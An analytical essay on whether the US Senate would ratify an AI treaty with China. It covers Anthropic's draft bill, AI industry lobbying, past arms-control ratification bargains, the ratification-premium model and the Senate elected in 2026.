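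Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker and seemed to put business interests ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

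The United States could not enforce a training cap through a law like this, because the draft would make the government prove that a particular model was about to cause great harm, and a cap has to stop a training run before the model exists. China would also be unlikely to trust evaluators paid by American companies. However, Congress could pass a separate law to carry out a treaty, and the draft was a first offer in a negotiation. Amodei called for speed limits a month later, so the company's position may have changed, but it has not published a bill that includes such limits and so far supports them only in principle.

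The AI industry has funded political groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both groups focused mainly on domestic law, so their spending is only indirect evidence of how companies would lobby on a treaty.

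### Models that may be too dangerous to sell

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. Researchers also fear that executives will put profit before safety. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, but these sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the article does not show how common these views are.

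If they are right, a cap would cost companies less than one would expect from their revenue, since a model that nobody can safely sell earns nothing from customers. Such a model could still help its owner do research, which is why some insiders favour keeping the best models inside the company. An agreement that restricted only the release of models would not limit that use. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases.

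The employees also have some power, because a few researchers do much of the work at the frontier and rival companies compete to hire them. Executives at the chemical makers faced no similar pressure from staff who thought the main product might be too dangerous to make.

### Would the leading companies welcome limits?

At the 1997 hearing, the publisher Steve Forbes argued that large companies support regulation because they cope with it better than small ones. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that chemical makers wanted to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran, which Webber angrily denied. People now make similar accusations about AI. Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about the employees' statement, noted that regulation could raise the cost of entering the market and help the largest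 companies keep their position.

How well the argument applies to AI depends on where an agreement sets its threshold. A duty that begins at 10^26 operations would apply to the leading companies but not to small ones. The draft treaty's requirement for approval above 10^22 operations would also cover many small developers, who would find the paperwork harder to afford.

Leading companies have a better reason to want a shared limit. Each spends heavily on its next model partly because its rivals do. Anthropic blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. A shared limit would let all of them slow down together. They may need the government to arrange it, because competitors that agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law. Amodei thinks coordinating the pace of development could give companies time for safety work "without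 sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI."

That is hard to reconcile with a ceiling that followers are free to reach. Companies that sell access to closed models would want the agreement to restrict the release of open-weight models too, because otherwise they would soon be competing with free equivalents. Open-weight developers would then have a strong reason to oppose the agreement. A speed limit would hurt the leading companies less than a ceiling would, but only if it slowed their Chinese rivals by as much.

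Companies might also accept federal or international rules in exchange for protection from other laws. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state rules, but not those on child safety or civil rights. A company that had passed an internationally agreed inspection could cite it in court as evidence of reasonable care. Such benefits could help persuade companies to support declaring training runs, but they are unlikely to compensate for a long pause.

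The chemical weapons precedent suggests that Congress could change the companies' interests by acting first. Once the United States had stopped making chemical weapons, the treaty mostly restrained other countries. Kokotajlo's proposal to regulate American AI companies before approaching China would work similarly. With a domestic limit in force, a treaty would add little for the companies beyond inspections, and it would bring their Chinese competitors under the same rule. The companies would then have good reason to support the treaty, even if they had fought the domestic law.

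## What the Senate would ask in return

Support from AI companies could make a treaty easier to pass, but the Constitution would still require approval from two-thirds of the senators present. When all 100 attend, that means 67 votes, so 34 senators can block a treaty.

Senators vote on a resolution of ratification and can attach conditions to it that bind the president. Adding a condition takes only a simple majority, according to the Government Publishing Office's guide to Senate procedure. Opponents can therefore help add conditions and still vote against the treaty. Presidents usually count their votes early and start making promises to the senators whose votes they still need.

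| Agreement and date of vote | President's party | For and against | Margin over two-thirds | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Democratic | 80–19 | +14 | 83% | 76% |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Republican | 93–5 | +27 | 98% | 91% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Democratic | 74–26 | +7 | 100% | 53% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | Democratic | 48–51 | −19 | 100% | 7% |
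| New START, 2010 | Democratic | 71–26 | +6 | 100% | 33% |

The percentages cover senators who voted yes or no. The first two rows come from *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018), and the 1997 row comes from the National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997). The last two rows come from the roll calls in the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) and the Congressional Record (2010). *The Ratification Premium* gives the Democratic share for New START as 90 per cent, but the roll call lists no Democrat among the 26 opponents.

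### The Joint Chiefs' safeguards, 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests alone. Even so, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, feared that the country would relax after signing it and let its weapons laboratories decline. Several senators shared the worry, including Henry Jackson, whose endorsement Kreps and colleagues call crucial. The chiefs agreed to support the treaty if President Kennedy accepted four safeguards:

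1. The United States would keep testing vigorously underground.
2. It would maintain modern weapons laboratories and the scientists to staff them.
3. It would stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere.
4. It would get better at detecting other countries' tests.

Kennedy accepted all four safeguards and repeated the promise in a letter to the Senate's leaders two weeks before the vote. The treaty's text did not change, and the two superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere. But the first safeguard committed the United States to continuing the underground tests that a complete ban would have ended, and it gave the laboratories a programme to defend. The United States carried out hundreds more underground nuclear explosions before it stopped in 1992.

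### Twenty-eight conditions, 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention had backing from both parties. *Statement on the Senate Decision To Bring the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Clinton 1997) pointed out that Reagan's administration had begun the treaty and George H. W. Bush's had signed it. Clinton still needed at least 22 Republican votes, and Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to defeat it.

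The White House and Republican senators worked out 28 conditions. Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described them as covering "virtually every issue of interest and concern". Several protected the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. One stopped the president from changing a 1975 order that allows American troops to use tear gas in some wartime situations, such as rescuing downed aircrews (Congressional Record, 1997). Another set rules for sharing American intelligence with the inspectors. A third barred inspectors from sending chemical samples taken in the United States abroad for analysis.

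Clinton also made promises outside the resolution. A week before the vote, he agreed to fold the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department, as Helms had long demanded. On the day of the vote, he wrote to the majority leader, Trent Lott, that he would be prepared to leave the convention if other members used it to spread chemical weapons technology. Before the final vote, the Senate rejected five further conditions, one of which would have kept the United States out until Russia joined. Lott then voted for the convention and Helms against it.

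These concessions weakened the inspections. Samples could be analyzed only in American laboratories, so foreign inspectors had fewer independent ways to confirm what a plant made. In 1998 Congress went further and let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Other members could cite both exemptions when they wanted their own.

The rule on samples would do less damage to an AI agreement, because Cankaya's monitoring system already keeps confidential data at the inspected site. A presidential right to turn inspectors away would do more damage, because China would claim the same right and could use it to keep inspectors out of the one data centre they most needed to see.

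### The nuclear modernisation pledge, 2010

When Barack Obama submitted New START in May 2010, he needed about nine Republican votes. Republicans looked to Jon Kyl of Arizona, a long-standing opponent of arms control treaties, to negotiate for them. Kyl wanted money to modernise nuclear weapons and the plants that make them. Obama offered $80 billion over ten years when he submitted the treaty. In November, after Republicans gained Senate seats in the midterm elections, he added $4.1 billion.

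Kyl then said he did not think the Senate could finish work on the treaty that year. A Senate staff member told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up". Obama left his offer in place and gained another endorser, Bob Corker of Tennessee. Former Republican secretaries of state also backed the treaty. Corker voted for it and Kyl voted against it.

The resolution turned much of the offer into conditions. Before the treaty took effect, Obama had to certify that he intended to modernise or replace America's nuclear bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines, and to speed up the design of two weapons facilities. He had to tell Russia that American missile defences would continue to improve. If Congress later failed to fund the ten-year plan, the president would have to report within 60 days on the shortfall and on whether staying in the treaty was still in the national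 interest.

This committed a president who had called for a world without nuclear weapons to rebuilding most of the American arsenal, though it didn't change the treaty's limits. The money was less certain than it looked, because Congress has to approve it each year. In 2012 the administration postponed one of the two facilities.

### Why promises failed in 1999

Clinton offered similar safeguards for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. He had adopted six in 1995, and three closely followed Kennedy's: modern laboratories, the ability to resume testing and better monitoring. Under the sixth, he would be prepared to leave the treaty if his officials could no longer certify that a vital weapon was safe and reliable. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs both testified in favour of ratification on these terms.

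Clinton lacked time to bargain and an influential Republican to bargain with. Arms Control Today's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* reports that Helms kept the treaty in his committee for two years. In September 1999 a Democratic senator threatened to hold up the Senate's business unless the treaty reached the floor. Lott, confident that it would lose, called for a quick vote. The Democrats accepted a schedule with 18 hours of debate and one amendment for each party. The INF Treaty, by comparison, had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor.

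The hearings that did take place went badly. The heads of the three weapons laboratories warned that maintaining warheads without tests meant entering "uncharted waters". A day later they clarified that they were confident in a fully funded programme. By then Clinton was trying to postpone the vote, but he would not promise to keep the treaty off the floor for the rest of his presidency. Sixty-two senators said they preferred a delay. All 100 had to agree to change the schedule, and a small group that included Helms and Kyl refused.

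Lott denied that party politics had decided the outcome, and some objections, about the ban's permanence and the detection of small tests, were serious. But the safeguards had partly addressed those concerns, and still only four Republicans voted yes. A president can offer a lot and still lose if the senators who control the timetable would rather defeat the treaty than improve it.

### Why a hawk pays less

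Kreps and colleagues disagree with the common view that only a hawk like Nixon could have gone to China. They think a dove could have gone too, but would have had to concede more to win domestic support. They call the extra concessions a ratification premium, and explain it with a formal model and two pairs of treaties.

In the model, a politician's satisfaction with military policy is

*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*).

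Here *m* is the share of its resources that the country devotes to its military, and *f* is the same share for its rival. The first term is what remains to use at home. The second is the country's share of whatever the rivals are contesting, multiplied by *g*, which is higher for hawks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country spends 15 per cent and its rival 10 per cent. A dove with a *g* of 0.4 would want to spend 10 per cent even if the rival cut nothing. A hawk with a *g* of 0.9 would want to spend 20 per cent. If the hawk signs a treaty that cuts spending, senators can infer that he trusts the rival to cut as well. They can't infer this from the dove's signature, because he wanted to cut anyway.

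A dovish president therefore needs the endorsement of a senator who knows the subject and is hawkish enough for colleagues to follow. That senator can ask for something in return, usually military spending that the treaty does not restrict. The endorsement is still informative when everyone knows the president made concessions to get it, because the senator would have demanded much more to support a dangerous deal.

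Each pair of treaties compares a Republican president with a Democratic one:

| Treaty | President | Main price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | A submarine and a bomber that he wanted anyway | Passed 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | Faster growth in defence spending, about 4% instead of 3% | Withdrawn before a vote |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush, Republican | Very little | Passed unanimously |
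| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | About $85 billion for nuclear modernisation | Passed 71–26 |

The second pair is more persuasive because the two treaties set similar limits on warheads and New START had much better verification. In the first pair, Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, wanted real increases of 4 to 5 per cent in the defence budget, and Carter had nearly met that demand when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Kreps and colleagues believe the treaty was close to passing, but nobody can know how the vote would have gone.

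Four treaties are too few to separate the effect of a president's reputation from everything else that changed between 1972 and 2010. Party loyalty is a particular problem, since a senator who distrusts a dovish president and one who wants to deny a rival party a victory behave the same way in the model. The theory can also explain any defeat on the grounds that the Senate's demands had grown too large. Still, the other votes fit the theory reasonably well. Reagan's INF Treaty passed easily, while Kennedy and Clinton had to give formal assurances.

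### Ways round a treaty vote

Kreps and colleagues expect growing polarisation to push presidents, especially Democrats, towards agreements that avoid a two-thirds vote. A president can ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as Nixon did with SALT I's limits on missiles. The Senate approved those limits by 88 to 2 and the House by 329 to 7. The Senate also added Jackson's amendment on equality, so senators can bargain under this procedure too.

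An ordinary law needs a simple majority in each house, although the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate. Any AI agreement that restricts private companies requires domestic legislation, and Congress could approve the agreement and set the rules for companies in a single act. A treaty would need 67 senators and then, in most cases, a separate law.

Presidents can also make executive agreements, which do not go to the Senate for approval, according to the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records*. A political commitment is weaker still because it has no legal force. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was one, and Trump abandoned it three years later. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September is also a promise between leaders, and a later president could drop it as easily.

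The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 restricts these shortcuts. It bars the executive branch from obliging the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or further legislation. The act was one reason Nixon took the missile limits to Congress.

Whether the act covers AI depends mostly on the word "armaments". A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would probably fall under the act if the ban were binding and large enough to matter. A cap on commercial training runs is harder to classify. The president's lawyers could argue that a model sold to banks is not an armament, and a senator could answer that the armed forces use the same models, so a cap limits what they can field. No court has settled the point. A president who relied on the narrower reading would still need Congress to make companies obey,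 and Congress could refuse.

| Agreement | Does the 1961 act apply? | Likely route | Senate votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | No | Executive agreement or political commitment | None |
| Declared training runs | Probably not | Law passed by both houses | Usually 60 |
| Cap or pause | Arguable | Treaty, or law passed by both houses | 67 for a treaty, usually 60 for a law |

### The Senate that takes office in January

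Republicans held 53 Senate seats and the Democratic caucus held 47 before the November 2026 elections (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). Democrats gained nine seats, which gives their caucus 56 in the new Congress, and they also have a majority in the House (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). The 56 include two senators who caucus with the Democrats but are not Democrats themselves (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

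An AI treaty backed by the whole Democratic caucus would need votes from 11 of the 44 Republicans, compared with 20 of 53 in the old Senate. Eleven is a quarter of Senate Republicans, a smaller share than voted for New START. Democrats will also control the committees and the calendar, so no opponent could hold a treaty in committee, as Helms did, or rush it to defeat, as Lott did.

But most of the Republicans who used to supply such votes have left office. Of the thirteen who voted for New START, only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska will still be in the Senate in January. The current majority leader, John Thune, voted against it, as did Jim Risch and Roger Wicker, two of the party's leading senators on foreign policy and defence.

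The 56 Democrats might not all vote yes either. On 23 September, a day before Trump was due to meet Xi in Washington, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to urge him to seek a formal agreement with China on developing, testing and using frontier AI models. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, and cited the verified nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as a precedent. They called for "technological verification" of any agreement, according to excerpts in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

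The letter is the clearest support yet from a group of senators for an AI agreement, but it commits them to very little. Asking a president to consider a pause is easier than voting for one whose terms would close an American company's training site. No Republicans signed the letter, and thirty members of the Democratic caucus didn't either. A few days earlier, a group of House Democrats had sent a milder appeal for diplomacy with China on AI (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026)). According to *Politico* (2026), an account of the senators' letter on the Greek news site Enikos, Trump had just told the United Nations that he rejected limits on AI development.

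### Support for caution and support for a treaty

Many Americans want AI to develop more slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought progress was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

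These answers would help a senator who wanted to regulate American companies. They are weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because a person can think AI is moving too fast and still object to Chinese inspectors, or to a limit that lets China catch up. Advocacy groups also ask for domestic rules first. In September a coalition asked the Senate for binding federal standards, compulsory independent audits and continued freedom for states to pass stricter laws, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). Its central demands would all work without China's agreement.

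Public opinion may not change many senators' votes. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey taken shortly before the New START vote in which most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. AI is more familiar to voters than warhead limits, so senators might feel more pressure over an AI treaty, including from voters who dislike dealing with China.

Restricting China has broader support in Congress than limiting AI jointly with China. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes two bills that Republicans agreed to add to the annual defence bill. One, from Tom Cotton of Arkansas, would require advanced chips to include location tracking. A House committee had approved a similar bill by 42 to 0. The other, from Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Its sponsors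 include Risch and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer.

Some Democrats want both kinds of policy. Elizabeth Warren signed Van Hollen's letter and appeared beside Schumer the same day to demand tighter controls on chips. A negotiator may have to choose between the two, since relief from export controls is one of the main things China would want from an agreement.

### What a president could offer

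More money for military AI would be the closest equivalent to Obama's offer, which worked in 2010 because New START did not limit what the new spending bought. The Pentagon could likewise buy drones, cyber defences and software that runs on existing models without breaching a cap on training. New data centres would be a riskier concession, because monitors would have to account for every additional chip and, in Gan's model, each one helps a future cheat catch up faster.

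Better monitoring would be a safer concession to offer the Senate. Kennedy and Clinton both promised it, and hawks tend to want it for its own sake. Funding intelligence on Chinese data centres, or research on devices to check them, would strengthen an agreement and give sceptical senators something they could cite to justify voting for it.

Senators might also revive the third safeguard of 1963 and insist that American companies stay ready to resume training. Staying ready would be expensive, because idle chips and teams earn nothing. But it could help deter cheating, since in Gan's example an agreement lasts longer if the leader can restart at once. China would have reason to ask for the same right, and each country might see the other's readiness as preparation to break out of the agreement.

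A president could appeal to senators by offering faster permits, new power lines or federal sites for energy and data centres in their states. Kreps and colleagues doubt that payments unrelated to defence work well for arms control, because a senator who endorses a deal has to persuade colleagues that it is safe, and a power station in their state doesn't help with that. Energy might be an exception if the senator could present it as insurance that would let the country build quickly if the agreement failed. It would still raise the same problem as other spending on data centres.

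Export controls are the concession that Republicans have come closest to naming. A president could promise to keep the existing controls, or to sign Cotton's and Ricketts's bills, in return for votes. Cotton's tracking requirement would also help verification, since a chip that reports its location is easier to keep on a registry. China, however, would have to accept an agreement that left its supply of chips restricted. Russia seems not to have minded Obama's spending on American warheads, but Chinese officials have already objected to the bills.

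Whatever else it received, the Senate would probably demand an exemption for national security. Judging by the 1997 conditions, the exemption might bar inspections at classified sites, let the president veto inspections at other sites, and strictly control any data that inspectors collect. An agreement to declare commercial training runs could still work with such an exemption, but a pause might not, because each country could keep training at its exempt sites.

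How much a president would have to concede to the Senate depends on who the president is. By the logic of Kreps and colleagues, Trump should have to make the fewest concessions. He has called for American dominance in AI and resisted limits on it, so Republicans would infer from his signing a cap that he thought it safe. Democrats who already want an agreement would find it hard to vote against one.

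But Trump's reputation on this subject is mixed. He has allowed sales of advanced chips to China, and Schumer accused him in September of giving away American export controls. If hawks in both parties saw an AI agreement as another concession for a trade deal, Trump would need endorsers too. Cotton, Ricketts and Risch would be obvious candidates, and they would probably start by asking for their bills. A Democratic president after 2029 would need the same senators and, if the pattern of the past half-century holds, would have to offer them more.
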